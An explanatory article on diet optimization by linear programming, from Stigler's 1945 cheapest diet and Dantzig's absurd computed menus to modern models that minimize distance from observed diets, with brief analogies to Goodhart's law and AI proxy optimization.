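# Keeping Optimizers Close to Existing Practice: Lessons from Diet Optimization Models

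## What is a diet optimization model, and why were the first results inedible?

A diet optimization model calculates how much of each food a person or a population should eat to minimize or maximize one quantity, such as cost, while meeting conditions such as nutritional requirements. Aid agencies, governments and researchers use these models to plan food aid, write dietary guidelines and look for diets that do less damage to the environment. *A Review of the Use of Linear Programming to Optimize Diets* (van Dooren, 2018) describes these uses in a survey of 52 studies. The field began in the 1940s with a search for the cheapest adequate diet, and its pioneers soon found that the mathematically optimal diet is often one that nobody would eat. Many modellers now address this by keeping the recommended diet close to what people already eat. AI researchers have developed similar methods for systems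 that they train to maximize a score.

### The cheapest adequate diet

George Stigler, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize, set out the classic version of the problem in a 1945 article, "The Cost of Subsistence". He wanted to find the cheapest combination of 77 foods that met nine daily minimums from the National Research Council: 3,000 calories, 70 grams of protein, and fixed amounts of calcium, iron, vitamin A, thiamine, riboflavin, niacin and vitamin C. He used retail prices for August 1939 from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

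To turn this into a model, let x₁ to x₇₇ stand for the quantity of each food. These unknowns are the decision variables. The objective function, the single quantity that the optimizer makes as small or as large as it can, is here the total cost. The constraints are the conditions that every permitted solution must meet. In symbols:

minimize c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

subject to aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ,₇₇x₇₇ ≥ bᵢ for each nutrient i from 1 to 9, with every xⱼ ≥ 0

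Here cⱼ is the price of a unit of food j, aᵢⱼ is the amount of nutrient i in that unit, and bᵢ is the requirement for that nutrient. The last condition rules out negative amounts of food. The problem is a linear program because every expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. In a memoir of the mathematician George Dantzig, the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes linear programming as the optimization of a linear function subject to finitely many linear constraints.

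Linearity is a strong assumption to make about eating. In the model, the three-hundredth pound of beans costs the same as the first and supplies the same protein, and the model doesn't account for people getting tired of beans.

Stigler had no systematic way to solve the problem, and complained that "there does not appear to be any direct method". He first struck out any food that some other food beat on every nutrient per dollar, then struck out others that a mixture of foods could beat. That left nine candidates. According to INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, an interview published by the professional society for operations research, he then tried a handful of the 510 possible ways to combine them. His best diet cost $39.93 a year, or about 11 cents a day.

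In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the US National Bureau of Standards used the same problem to test the simplex method, Dantzig's new procedure for solving linear programs exactly. Nine clerks with hand-operated desk calculators spent about 120 man-days on it. They found that the true minimum was $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's solution.

Stigler's quantities survive in Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, and his food data in Google's *The Stigler Diet Problem*, a programming tutorial. Solving the problem again on the tutorial's data gives a total of $39.66, three cents below the clerks' figure, and the following comparison:

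| Food | Stigler's diet (per year) | Cost | Exact optimum (per year) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat flour | 370 lb | $13.33 | 299 lb | $10.77 |
| Dried navy beans | 285 lb | $16.80 | 378 lb | $22.28 |
| Cabbage | 111 lb | $4.11 | 111 lb | $4.09 |
| Spinach | 23 lb | $1.85 | 23 lb | $1.83 |
| Evaporated milk | 57 cans | $3.84 | none | |
| Beef liver | none | | 2.6 lb | $0.69 |

The exact solution saves a few cents but is less appetizing, because it drops the milk and raises the beans to slightly over a pound a day, weighed dry.

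### Why the list of foods is so short

Stigler started with 77 foods and ended with five, mainly because the mathematics of linear programs nearly guarantees a short list. Poor data or odd prices contributed little.

Each possible diet is a point in a space with 77 dimensions, one for each food. The constraints limit the diets to a region with flat sides. If a linear objective has a minimum over this region, it reaches that minimum at a corner, though other points may tie. At a corner, at least 77 constraints hold exactly. Only nine constraints concern nutrients, so at least 68 of those that hold exactly must be of the form xⱼ = 0, which means that food j is absent. A diet at a corner therefore contains at most nine foods.

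A swapping argument gives the same result and may be easier to believe. Suppose a diet contains ten foods and meets nine requirements exactly. With ten quantities to adjust and only nine totals to hold fixed, some swap among the foods leaves every nutrient total unchanged. The cost of the diet changes at a constant rate along that swap, so in one direction it falls or stays level. The optimizer can keep swapping in that direction until one of the foods runs out, without raising the cost. The objective function gives no value to variety, so there is no benefit to keeping a tenth food.

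The limit is usually lower than nine foods, because only binding constraints count towards it. A binding constraint is one that the solution meets exactly, so loosening it would change the result. On Google's data, the optimal diet has five foods and exactly meets five requirements, which are those for calories, calcium, vitamin A, riboflavin and vitamin C. Because the diet contains so many beans, it also supplies twice the required protein and five times the required iron, so those two requirements don't bind.

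Adding more nutrient requirements helps only a little. *The Diet Problem Revisited* (Bassi, 1976) solved the problem for 117 foods at 1975 supermarket prices, with sixteen requirements instead of nine. The resulting diet had seven foods: beef kidneys, powdered milk, red beans, cabbage, spinach and two kinds of flour. Exactly seven of the sixteen requirements came out at 100 percent of the allowance. A later update, summarized in INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), reached twelve foods for a man, but they included more than seven tablespoons of lard a day and about a hundredth of an ounce of beef liver.

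Changing the objective doesn't solve the problem either. In an article also titled *The Diet Problem Revisited*, the economist Paul E. Smith (1961) reasoned that prosperous Americans needed to lose weight more than they needed to save money, so he minimized calories instead of cost. Although he had already excluded some foods as unpalatable, the optimal daily diet was 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ, for a total of 349 calories. Smith had set minimums for eight nutrients but none for energy, so the model allowed a starvation diet.

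Stigler saw this problem from the start. "No one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone," he wrote, in a passage reproduced on the economics blog Conversable Economist. He noted that professional dietitians' low-cost diets cost two or three times as much as his own, and attributed the difference to palatability, variety, the prestige of certain foods and other cultural factors. He still thought it useful to calculate the bare physical minimum separately, to show how much of a food budget went to nutrition and how much to everything else. The calculation is reasonable for that purpose, but not for planning what people will actually eat.

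### Dantzig's diet

Dantzig tried to follow a diet from an optimization model himself. He had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, in 1952, and his doctor told him to lose weight. Most of what follows comes from the long extracts on Conversable Economist of his 1990 essay, *The Diet Problem*. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought the plan was crazy because people in their trade solved models for others to follow.

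Cost didn't matter this time, so Dantzig needed a new objective function. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he decided to maximize the feeling of being full. He scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. He limited himself to 1,500 calories a day, kept the nutritional requirements, and entered data on more than 500 foods into RAND's IBM 701 computer. His wife Anne agreed to cook whatever diet it produced.

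On the first day she telephoned at about five o'clock to ask what to make. Dantzig read her the list, which she found a bit weird but conceivable, and then gave the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. The cause was an error in the data. His source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the model counted its whole weight as filling. Vinegar also has very few calories, so the calorie limit did little to restrict the amount. Dantzig "decided that vinegar wasn't a food" and deleted it.

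The next day's optimal diet included 200 bouillon cubes. This time the data may have been accurate, but the model had no limit on salt because the nutritional requirements Dantzig used did not include one. He dissolved four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements set no maximum for salt, the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Nobody had written the limit down because people had not needed it. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day.

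The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. The model had no upper limit on bran either, and Anne doubted that Dantzig would survive long enough to reach the hospital. She offered him a couple of cupfuls at most, so he put a cap on bran. The following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Dantzig explained that the two foods apparently had similar nutritional contents. He had capped only bran, so the optimizer switched to its nearest substitute.

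At this point Anne Dantzig ended the experiment. She had been studying the computer's menus and told her husband that some of their ideas were good. She put him on her own diet, which drew on those ideas, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig was writing almost forty years later and did not always tell the story the same way, so the details may not be reliable. In the INFORMS interview, he gives the amount of vinegar as "a couple of gallons" and the limit on bouillon as two cubes. He also wrote in the essay that the bouillon cap "was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming first began". That is hard to confirm. Dantzig did publish on upper bounds in 1955, but Abraham Charnes and Carlton Lemke had written on linear programs with bounded variables the year before. In both versions, the model produced an absurd menu, Dantzig changed the model to fix it, and the next day's menu was absurd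 in a new way.

A model that maximizes its objective needs such limits. Paul Smith pointed out that his own model would have no finite solution if it were changed to maximize calories, unless another constraint set a maximum capacity. In a least-cost model, price discourages large quantities because every extra pound of beans adds to the total cost. Dantzig's model favored larger quantities, and only the constraints he had remembered to include limited them.

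Dantzig wanted to feel full, and he used dry weight as a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for fullness. It was a sensible rough guide to ordinary foods. But a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes it hard. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed it in monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen. The simplest, called regressional, fits the vinegar well because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. If Dantzig had looked up a few foods at random, the mistaken entry would probably have done no harm. But the computer was searching more than 500 foods for the highest score, and a false zero for water content could produce one. AI researchers face the same problem because they train systems to do well on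 measurable stand-ins for what people want. The paper argues that these effects matter more the harder a system optimizes the proxy, which makes them especially serious for AI.

### The first repairs

Dantzig fixed his model's absurd results one at a time, while the economist Victor E. Smith tried to build palatability in from the beginning. Smith did this in a 1959 article on linear programming models for palatable human diets and then in a book, *Electronic Computation of Human Diets*. Locks describes the book's sequence of models. The first, which Smith called the "midget model", considered only nutrition. For a family of three in Lansing, Michigan, at May 1955 prices, it chose milk, margarine, carrots, potatoes, ham butts and enriched flour, at 33.6 cents per person per day. Smith then allowed for cooking aids such as baking powder and mustard. He required foods that people eat together,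 such as bread and butter, to appear together, and he set maximums for some foods and fixed amounts for others.

In his largest model, Smith required a minimum quantity of each of the 41 foods that at least 90 percent of families in a purchasing survey had consumed. The optimized diet contained 62 foods and cost 52.3 cents per person per day, about 56 percent more than the midget model's diet. These minimums are early acceptability constraints, limits meant to keep the optimized diet one that people would eat. They also prevent the diet from shrinking to a short list of foods, since a food with a positive minimum can never drop to zero, so the variety came from the survey rather than the optimizer.

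In 1964, Joseph Balintfy, then at Tulane University, designed a program to choose dishes, as people do, instead of the individual ingredients used in the diet problem. It picked from several hundred menu items, such as orange juice or beef stew, each with a standard recipe. Someone had already found these recipes acceptable, so a menu could not include a pound of dry beans unless a recipe called for it. The program chose one item for each part of a fixed menu, such as the appetizer, entrée, starch and vegetable, to meet the day's nutritional needs at the lowest total cost. To prevent monotony, Balintfy used surveys of how often people wanted a dish, and barred each item from returning until a set number of days had passed.

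Balintfy compared the results with a hospital's own menus over two weeks. Excluding bread and drinks, the hospital's menus cost 82.86 cents per person per day in raw food, and the program's cost 58.55 cents. The hospital's menus also fell short on some nutrient on six of the fourteen days, while the program's never did. Balintfy expected that computers would be unable to fully account for taste for some time, so a dietitian could review each day's menu, require a particular dish (fish on a Friday, for example) and have the program rebalance the rest. He credited Andrew Vazsonyi with the suggestion.

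Balintfy's system and Dantzig's experiment both counted as solutions to "the diet problem". *Is the "Diet Problem" Identical to the "Menu Planning Problem"?*, a 1970 note in *Management Science*, objected to the shared name. It argued that "diet problem" should refer only to blending animal feed, where the problem is simple and the data are complete and reliable. Planning human menus also involves monotony and the practicalities of a kitchen, so the note proposed that textbooks switch their examples to feedstuffs. Not all textbooks did, but the distinction is a good one. Least-cost programming has been very successful for feeding chickens and cattle, because the cost of feed is more or less what a farmer cares about, whereas most of what people want from dinner is not captured by its cost.

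Locks estimated the cost of palatability using 392 foods from supermarkets in Stillwater, Oklahoma, at January 1976 prices. His first model considered nutrition alone and capped every food at 90 servings a month, or one per meal. The resulting diet cost 52 cents a day and contained 20 foods, but its monthly servings included 90 each of white sugar and brown sugar, 89 of chocolate snaps and 88 of vanilla wafers. Calories were expensive to supply and sugar was a cheap source of them, so when one sugary food reached its cap, the model added another, much as Dantzig's model had moved from bran to molasses.

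Locks's second model used the dietitian's separation rating, the minimum number of meals between two servings of the same food. A food with a rating of 8 could appear in at most one meal in nine, or ten times a month. He also added minimums for whole categories such as vegetables and milk, maximums for others (no more than four candy bars), and a serving of tartar sauce with every serving of fish. The resulting diet had 68 foods, and two nutritional consultants thought it relatively good. It cost $1.15 a day, a little over twice as much as the first, a ratio that agrees well with what Stigler had observed about dietitians in 1945. The minimum for bread and cereal products, together with the other constraints, fixed their number at exactly 120 servings a month, which Locks conceded in a footnote might be unreasonable.

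All of these models still minimized cost and relied on constraints to keep the diets edible. By the 1990s some researchers had concluded that minimizing cost was the wrong objective for human diets. *Linear programming techniques for the construction of palatable human diets* (1994) states that it leads to diets that are unpalatable both to people in general and to the individual in question. By then, as van Dooren describes, Soden and Fletcher at the University of Salford had started instead from what a person was already eating, and had the computer look for the smallest changes that would meet the nutritional targets.

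## How do modellers keep an optimized diet close to what people eat?

Soden and Fletcher had the computer look for the smallest changes to an existing diet, which is now the usual approach. *Application of acceptability in dietary optimisation models* (Baungaard, Aceves-Martins and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 49 studies from 2013 to 2025 whose modellers called the resulting diets acceptable. Of these, 31 minimized change or expenditure, which the review counts as one category, and 32 set lower or upper bounds on foods, so at least 14 did both.

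### Minimizing distance

These models start from an observed diet, which is what a survey records a population or person as eating. Distance is a number for how far another diet lies from it. Lengle, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Nutritionally adequate, healthy, and climate-friendly diets following the Nordic Nutrition Recommendations 2023*, averaged the diets of 1,787 Norwegian adults and sorted the 1,507 foods that appeared into 53 groups. If oⱼ is the observed daily amount of group j and xⱼ is the optimized amount, their objective was to

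minimize ((x₁ − o₁)/o₁)² + ((x₂ − o₂)/o₂)² + … + ((x₅₃ − o₅₃)/o₅₃)²

Each bracket is the change in one food group as a fraction of what people eat now, so halving any group adds 0.25 to the total. Other models use unsquared changes or changes in grams, which can alter the result a lot.

Without constraints, the model would return the observed diet, so it changes that diet only to satisfy them. The average Norwegian diet had too much saturated fat and sodium and too little fiber and folate. Lengle and colleagues also required at least 250 grams a day each of fruit and vegetables, and no more than 350 grams a week of cooked red meat. Meeting the nutrition and health targets lowered greenhouse gas emissions by 9 percent. The researchers then tightened a limit on emissions in steps of 5 percent until no diet satisfied every constraint. The last diet that did had emissions 30 percent below the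 present level. When they kept ruminant meat, such as beef and lamb, at or above its current 62 grams a day, the largest reduction in emissions was 15 percent.

Minimizing distance also prevents the very short food lists of the early models, because a food stays at its observed amount unless changing it helps meet the constraints. If the model adds up the sizes of the percentage changes without squaring them, the counting argument that explained Stigler's five foods now limits how many foods change. Apart from foods that reach a bound, no more foods need to change than there are other binding constraints.

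### Bounds on single foods

Distance alone does not prevent odd quantities. In preliminary runs, the Norwegian model raised eggs to as many as 14 a week, so Lengle and colleagues capped them at one a day. Most modellers set bounds on many foods from the start:

lⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ uⱼ for each food j

Modellers often cap intake at the 95th percentile, the amount that only one person in twenty exceeds, because at least some people already eat that much. Schäfer, Boeing and colleagues (2025) used the 5th and 95th percentiles in *A methodological framework for deriving the German food-based dietary guidelines 2024*. They chose the 95th over the 90th because the 90th would have limited vegetables to 202 grams a day instead of 263, leaving less room for a healthy diet.

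If more than one person in twenty reports eating none of a food, its 5th percentile intake is zero, and a lower limit set there allows the model to remove the food. Lengle and colleagues instead set the limit at a tenth of the average intake, which keeps at least a small amount of every food group in the diet. They also fixed water, coffee, tea and spices at their observed amounts, and loosened the sodium limit slightly to allow for the spices.

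Some models allow each food to vary between 80 and 120 percent of current intake, so that 0.8oⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ 1.2oⱼ. This is reasonable for bread but very restrictive for a food that people rarely eat. If a population averages 10 grams of lentils a day, the model can raise that only to 12. Baungaard and colleagues found no consensus on how wide the bounds should be.

Poor families might also eat little of a food, such as dairy, because they can't afford it, even if they would happily eat more. In *Planning dietary improvements without additional costs for low-income individuals in Brazil*, Verly-Jr, Sichieri and colleagues (2019) designed diets for poor households but took their bounds from households at all incomes in the same region. They ran the model with upper bounds at the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles, which they called rigorous, moderate and flexible.

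Bounds of this kind apply to one food at a time, so a diet can satisfy all of them and still combine amounts that nobody may eat together, such as the 95th percentile of both lentils and herring. Modellers often deal with the remaining problems much as Dantzig did, by looking at the results and capping whatever seems absurd. Schäfer and colleagues kept sauces and composite dishes from rising above their average amounts, because each supplies many nutrients and the model would otherwise favor them. Rocabois, Tompa and colleagues (2022), in *Diet Optimization for Sustainability*, limited the increase in milk to one 150-gram serving a day, because their model of French diets otherwise added far too much. Sturm, Klausmann and colleagues (2026), in *A path to sustainable and healthy diets*, capped fruit juice at 80 milliliters a day in a model for Austria's vegetarian guidelines, because the model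 was relying on it too heavily. These caps are sensible, but they make the final diet depend partly on what the modellers happened to notice.

### Limits on food groups, variety and cooking skill

When Dantzig capped bran, his model switched to molasses. A limit on a whole group prevents that kind of substitution within the group:

sum of xⱼ over all foods j in group G ≤ U

where U is the most that the model may include from the group. Verly, Darmon and colleagues (2020), in *Reaching culturally acceptable and adequate diets at the lowest cost increment*, set U at the average portion size for the group. They applied a similar rule to single foods: the optimized diet could contain no more of a food than people eat, on average, on a day when they eat it at all.

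Limits can also apply to the whole diet. In one study that van Dooren describes, Matthieu Maillot and colleagues kept the total weight of food below 115 percent of what each person currently ate. Without such a limit, a model can meet its targets by including more bulky, low-calorie food than a person could eat.

Variety is harder to define. Some modellers constrain it directly, but Baungaard and colleagues found no agreement on how many foods a diet should contain. A simple substitute is to set minimum amounts above zero for individual foods, as Victor Smith did in the 1950s.

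Modellers can account for cooking skill by limiting the list of foods. According to Baungaard and colleagues, a 2013 model for New Zealand by Wilson and colleagues included a "food skills constraint" that excluded flour, lentils, semolina, couscous and dried peas. The constraint sets xⱼ = 0 for every food that takes more than minimal skill to prepare. This addresses a real obstacle, but it is rather blunt, since it also excludes foods that many people can cook, such as lentils. A model by Donati and colleagues used typical meals to keep suitable foods together, such as biscuits with tea, and to avoid serving beef and chicken in the same meal.

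### The smallest change that meets the targets

Most of these models share a structure:

minimize D(x), the distance from the observed diet

subject to:

- enough of each nutrient, and not too much of those with an upper limit
- total cost ≤ a budget
- total emissions ≤ a limit
- lower and upper bounds on foods and food groups

Models differ in their constraints. The model that Verly-Jr and colleagues used, for example, required the new diet to cost the same as the current diet but did not include emissions. Stigler's model minimized cost, whereas these models treat it as a constraint. They therefore stop changing the diet once it meets the targets, rather than cutting cost or emissions further.

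A model can also minimize cost and make closeness a constraint, as Verly and colleagues did. For a food with average intake m, they set the upper bound at m + d grams, subject to the cap on portion size, and the lower bound at m²/(m + d). With m = 50 and d = 50, the food could range from 25 to 100 grams. The lower bound was always above zero, so the model could not remove a food entirely. They increased d one gram at a time, up to 300 grams, for each of 108 population groups defined by state and income. For most groups, a diet first became feasible when d was between 15 and 40 grams. These first feasible diets cost an average of $2.58 per person per day, compared with $2.16 for the observed diets, and the cost fell as the bounds widened.

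The ε-constraint method, a standard way to map a trade-off, optimizes one quantity while tightening a limit on another step by step. *Shifting towards optimized healthy and sustainable Dutch diets* used it to find the highest diet-quality score possible at each level of emissions.

### When a penalty gives the same answer

A modeller can instead put the goal into the objective and subtract a penalty for distance:

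maximize G(x) − β × D(x)

Here G(x) is the benefit, such as emissions saved, and β sets how heavily distance counts against it. Sturm and colleagues used a version of this, minimizing a weighted sum of distance from the observed diet (30 percent), environmental impact (35 percent) and disease burden (35 percent). They chose these weights by varying the weight on distance in steps of five percentage points, looking for a realistic diet that reduced environmental impact by at least 45 percent. The resulting diet reduced emissions by 58 percent. Some of that probably comes from removing meat, but in this kind of model further cuts keep improving the score after the diet meets the target. A smallest-change model would go past 45 percent only if some other constraint required it.

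The two approaches are nevertheless closely related. Suppose a smallest-change model must achieve a benefit of at least g, so it minimizes D(x) subject to G(x) ≥ g. The method of Lagrange multipliers moves the constraint into the objective, with a price λ:

minimize D(x) − λ(G(x) − g)

Since λ and g are fixed, λg doesn't affect which diet is best. Dividing by λ and reversing the sign gives the penalty form above, with β = 1/λ. In a convex problem, every binding target has some λ for which the smallest-change diet also solves the penalty problem. Here, convex means that any mixture of two permitted diets is also permitted, that each further step away from the observed diet adds at least as much distance as the last, and that each further step brings no more benefit than the last. The multiplier λ also gives the extra distance required per unit of a small increase in the target.

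For example, suppose the only possible change is to eat less beef. Let s be the fraction removed, so that emissions from beef also fall by s, and let the distance from the current diet be s². If the target is a 30 percent cut, the smallest change that meets it is s = 0.3. The penalty model maximizes s − βs², which is highest at s = 1/(2β). Setting β to 5/3 therefore gives the same 30 percent cut.

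The modeller has to find that β, and it stops matching the target if conditions change. If a better meat substitute halves the distance for every cut, to s²/2, the penalty model with β = 5/3 cuts beef by 60 percent. If the distance doubles to 2s², it cuts beef by only 15 percent. The model with a target still cuts beef by 30 percent, whatever the distance. A target suits a goal that the diet has to meet, such as enough iron. A penalty makes more sense when more benefit is always better and the modeller can say how much change a given benefit is worth.

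Linear distances make a penalty harder to tune. If the distance is s instead of s², the model maximizes s − βs. It removes all the beef when β is below 1 and none when β is above 1. When β is 1, every cut scores the same, so the 30 percent cut is a solution, but no value of β makes it the only one. Larger linear models have more intermediate solutions but still jump between them as the weights change. This matters because linear programming is the most common method in the review by Baungaard and colleagues, and the default in the Austrian model.

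If the problem isn't convex, the right penalty weight β may not exist. Suppose a program must choose one of three complete menus, which save 0, 5 and 10 units of emissions at distances of 0, 6 and 10 from the current diet. A target of 5 units selects the middle menu, but no value of β does, because the middle menu beats the first only if β is below 5/6 and beats the last only if β is above 5/4. Programs that choose whole dishes, as Balintfy's did, can run into this problem.

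### When no diet meets every target

A smallest-change model may have no solution. Verly-Jr and colleagues divided Brazil into 89 areas and found that no diet within the bounds met all the nutritional targets in any of them. An ordinary solver would return only that the problem is infeasible, which is little help to food policy planners.

Modellers can avoid this by adding slack terms, which let the diet miss a target at a price. For a nutrient with a minimum, Schäfer and colleagues defined the shortfall as

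(requirement − intake) / requirement, or zero if the diet meets the requirement

They used a matching formula for nutrients with a maximum. The objective then becomes

minimize D(x) + W × (sum of all shortfalls and excesses)

where W is a large weight. If the requirement for calcium is 1,000 milligrams and the diet supplies 900, the shortfall is 0.1. With a weight of, say, 10,000, that adds 1,000 to the objective, so the optimizer will usually accept very large changes in food before it accepts the shortfall.

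If some diet meets every target, a large enough W makes no difference to the result. With unsquared shortfalls, W only has to exceed the reduction in distance that each unit of shortfall would allow, which the Lagrange multiplier measures. Squared shortfalls can leave the diet slightly short of a target at any finite W, because squaring a very small shortfall makes it almost zero. The diets in the German models met all the nutrient goals.

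Verly-Jr and colleagues first used a routine in their software to identify the targets that made each problem infeasible, most often those for calcium, zinc, fiber, sodium, saturated and trans fats, and vitamins A, D and E. They then removed these constraints and added the relative deviations from the targets to the objective. Unlike Schäfer and colleagues, they gave these deviations no extra weight, so a 10 percent shortfall in calcium counted the same as a 10 percent change in one food. Even with no increase in cost, the new diets still raised fiber by up to 46 percent and calcium by up to 42 percent.

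Several constraints could cause a shortfall in calcium. The calcium requirement may be too strict for the available foods, or the cap on dairy or the budget may be too tight. The modeller can loosen each in turn to find out which. Sometimes modellers change a target before the final run. Lengle and colleagues lowered the selenium requirement from 82.5 to 65 micrograms a day because the higher figure forced large changes in the diet.

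*Developing feasible healthy diets for Ethiopian women of reproductive age* minimized the nutritional deficit, measured as each woman's largest nutrient deviation, while capping the percentage change in each food group. The caps guarantee that the diet changes only to a limited extent, but the resulting diet may still be nutritionally inadequate.

### Whose diet is the starting point?

In the review by Baungaard and colleagues, 41 of the 49 studies modelled a whole population or subgroup, seven modelled individuals, and one did both. Population models usually start from an average diet, which few people eat. If half the population drinks half a liter of milk a day and the other half drinks none, the average is a quarter of a liter, an amount nobody drinks. The average Norwegian diet contained a little of all 1,507 foods in the survey. In Austria, Sturm and colleagues had too few vegetarians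 in their data, so they measured how far their vegetarian diet was from the average diet of a mostly meat-eating population, which included 147 grams of meat and fish a day.

Individual models solve a separate problem for each person. In 2010 Maillot and colleagues did so for 1,171 French adults who had kept seven-day food records. According to Aprifel's summary of the work, *Individual diet modeling translates nutrient recommendations into realistic and individual-specific food choices*, each new diet kept the person's calories the same and met recommendations for 32 nutrients with the least possible change. The model gave priority to foods the person already ate and avoided reducing them where possible. If other foods were necessary, it gave priority to those popular in France.

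The model found an adequate diet for every participant, and these diets varied from person to person about as much as the original ones had. The amount of sweets fell for half the participants and rose for the other half, which an average would hide. But some changes were nearly universal. The model added walnuts and fatty fish whenever a person's diet lacked them.

Emissions are more awkward for individual models, because governments set targets for countries. If every person must cut emissions by 30 percent, somebody who eats little meat has to make the same proportional cut as somebody who eats a great deal. Rocabois and colleagues addressed this with INDIGOO, short for Individual Diet Including Global Objectives Optimization. It solves for everyone at once:

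minimize the sum of every person's distance from their own observed diet

subject to each person's nutritional requirements and food limits, and total emissions across the population ≤ 70 percent of the current level

The researchers compared INDIGOO with separate models for 1,918 French adults. When each person had to cut emissions by 30 percent, 93.5 percent of them had a workable diet, compared with 97.5 percent under INDIGOO. Among people with a workable diet in both versions, INDIGOO reduced the average change in diet from 74 to 69 percent, measured by adding up each person's percentage changes in food. This modest gain was uneven. INDIGOO let emissions rise for 6.4 percent of people, by 11 percent on average, and their diets changed much less than under the uniform rule. Among the others, the third with the largest cuts reduced emissions by 45 percent on average and had to change their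 diets somewhat more than under the uniform rule. INDIGOO applies the same Lagrange multiplier on emissions to everyone, so the cuts fall where they require the least change in diet.

Models of individual diets need better data than models of an average diet. A one- or two-day survey can give a reasonable national average but miss much of what any particular person eats, so the model will treat familiar foods as unfamiliar.

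### Mixing real diets

All the models described so far build a diet food by food, so they can combine foods in proportions that nobody eats. In *Designing healthier and acceptable diets using data envelopment analysis*, Kanellopoulos, Gerdessen and colleagues (2020) combined whole diets instead. Data envelopment analysis was originally a way to compare how efficiently organizations, such as banks, turn inputs into outputs. Here the inputs are nutrients that people should limit, and the outputs are nutrients they should get more of.

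The researchers divided 1,735 Dutch adults into six groups by age and sex, and scored their diets on three nutrients to limit (sodium, saturated fat and added sugar) and nine to encourage. A diet is efficient if no mixture of diets from the same group gives more of the good nutrients for the same amount of the bad ones, or less of the bad for the same amount of the good. For everyone else, the model then builds a new diet x from the efficient ones:

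x = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ, with every wₖ ≥ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Each dₖ is the complete diet of a real person, and wₖ is its share of the mixture. The model chooses the mixture whose foods are closest to a given person's current diet, from those that are at least as healthy as that diet. The modeller no longer has to set a bound for each food, because a mixture can't contain more of any food than the diet in it that has the most of that food.

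This guarantee is limited, however, because even a population average is a mixture of real diets. Half a vegan's diet plus half a steak lover's may suit neither of them. Combining only the diets of people of the same age and sex, and choosing the mixture closest to the person's own diet, makes a poor fit less likely but doesn't rule it out. The method also can't supply what nobody in the group eats, and the Dutch mixtures still fell short of the recommended amount of iron. The method is still used, most recently in *Optimizing Japanese dietary patterns to improve nutritional quality, reduce environmental impact*, where some participants had no feasible mixture.

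### What modellers mean by "acceptable"

Kanellopoulos and colleagues adopted the method partly to avoid the subjectivity of hand-set limits, and the review shows why that is a concern. Thirteen of the 49 studies did not define acceptability. The other 36 defined it to some degree, but few did so clearly. Some referred to "cultural acceptability" without saying what that meant for the foods in the model. The most common ideas were that a diet should fit the local culture or consist of familiar foods. Baungaard and colleagues also found that researchers set bounds and other constraints mainly from their own expertise, and used information from the public only as model data, chiefly surveys of what people ate. Very few studies assessed whether the finished diets were acceptable.

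## Does it matter how distance from the current diet is measured?

Two modellers who start from the same observed diet and set the same nutritional targets can still recommend different foods if they calculate distance differently. Most modellers use one of four formulas. As before, oⱼ and xⱼ are the observed and optimized amounts of food j. Vertical bars give the size of a change, whether up or down.

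- Linear grams: |x₁ − o₁| + |x₂ − o₂| + … + |xₙ − oₙ|
- Linear relative: |x₁ − o₁|/o₁ + |x₂ − o₂|/o₂ + … + |xₙ − oₙ|/oₙ
- Squared grams: (x₁ − o₁)² + (x₂ − o₂)² + … + (xₙ − oₙ)²
- Squared relative: ((x₁ − o₁)/o₁)² + ((x₂ − o₂)/o₂)² + … + ((xₙ − oₙ)/oₙ)²

Distance can be measured in grams, so that 20 extra grams of butter count the same as 20 extra grams of water, or relative to current intake, so that doubling butter counts the same as doubling water. Each further step away from a food's current amount counts the same unless the changes are squared. Squaring makes each step count more than the one before, so several small changes can score better than one large one.

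All four measures are in use. *Approximately Half of Total Protein Intake by Adults Must be Animal-Based* used linear grams for 207 foods, while *Exploring Nutrient-Adequate Sustainable Diet Scenarios That Are Plant-Based but Animal-Optimized* (Huppertz, Blom and colleagues, 2025) used squared grams for 207 Dutch foods. *Assessing the Cost of Nutritionally Adequate and Low-Climate Impact Diets in Finland* used squared relative distance, as did the Norwegian model of Lengle and colleagues. Germany's guideline model uses linear relative distance. Other measures include a logarithmic formula that the US government has used to set food benefits. AI researchers have their own measures of how far a system's behavior has moved.

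### Bread and beans

Suppose a person eats 200 grams of bread and 10 grams of beans a day, and needs 10 more grams of fiber. Bread supplies 0.05 grams of fiber per gram and beans supply 0.10. If b and n are the extra grams of bread and beans, the new diet has to satisfy

0.05b + 0.10n = 10

Ignoring calories and every other limit, the four formulas give these answers:

| Distance | Extra bread | Extra beans | New diet |
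|---|---|---|---|
| Linear grams | none | 100 g | 200 g bread, 110 g beans |
| Linear relative | 200 g | none | 400 g bread, 10 g beans |
| Squared grams | 40 g | 80 g | 240 g bread, 90 g beans |
| Squared relative | about 198 g | about 1 g | 398 g bread, 11 g beans |

If distance is measured as the total number of grams changed, every extra gram adds the same amount to the distance. A gram of beans has twice the fiber of a gram of bread, so the model adds only beans.

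With linear relative distance, the penalty for changing a food is proportional to the percentage change. Raising bread by 1 percent adds 2 grams of bread and 0.1 grams of fiber, while raising beans by 1 percent adds 0.1 grams of beans and 0.01 grams of fiber. Bread therefore provides ten times as much fiber per percentage point. Doubling bread would supply all the fiber needed, whereas beans would have to rise by 1,000 percent.

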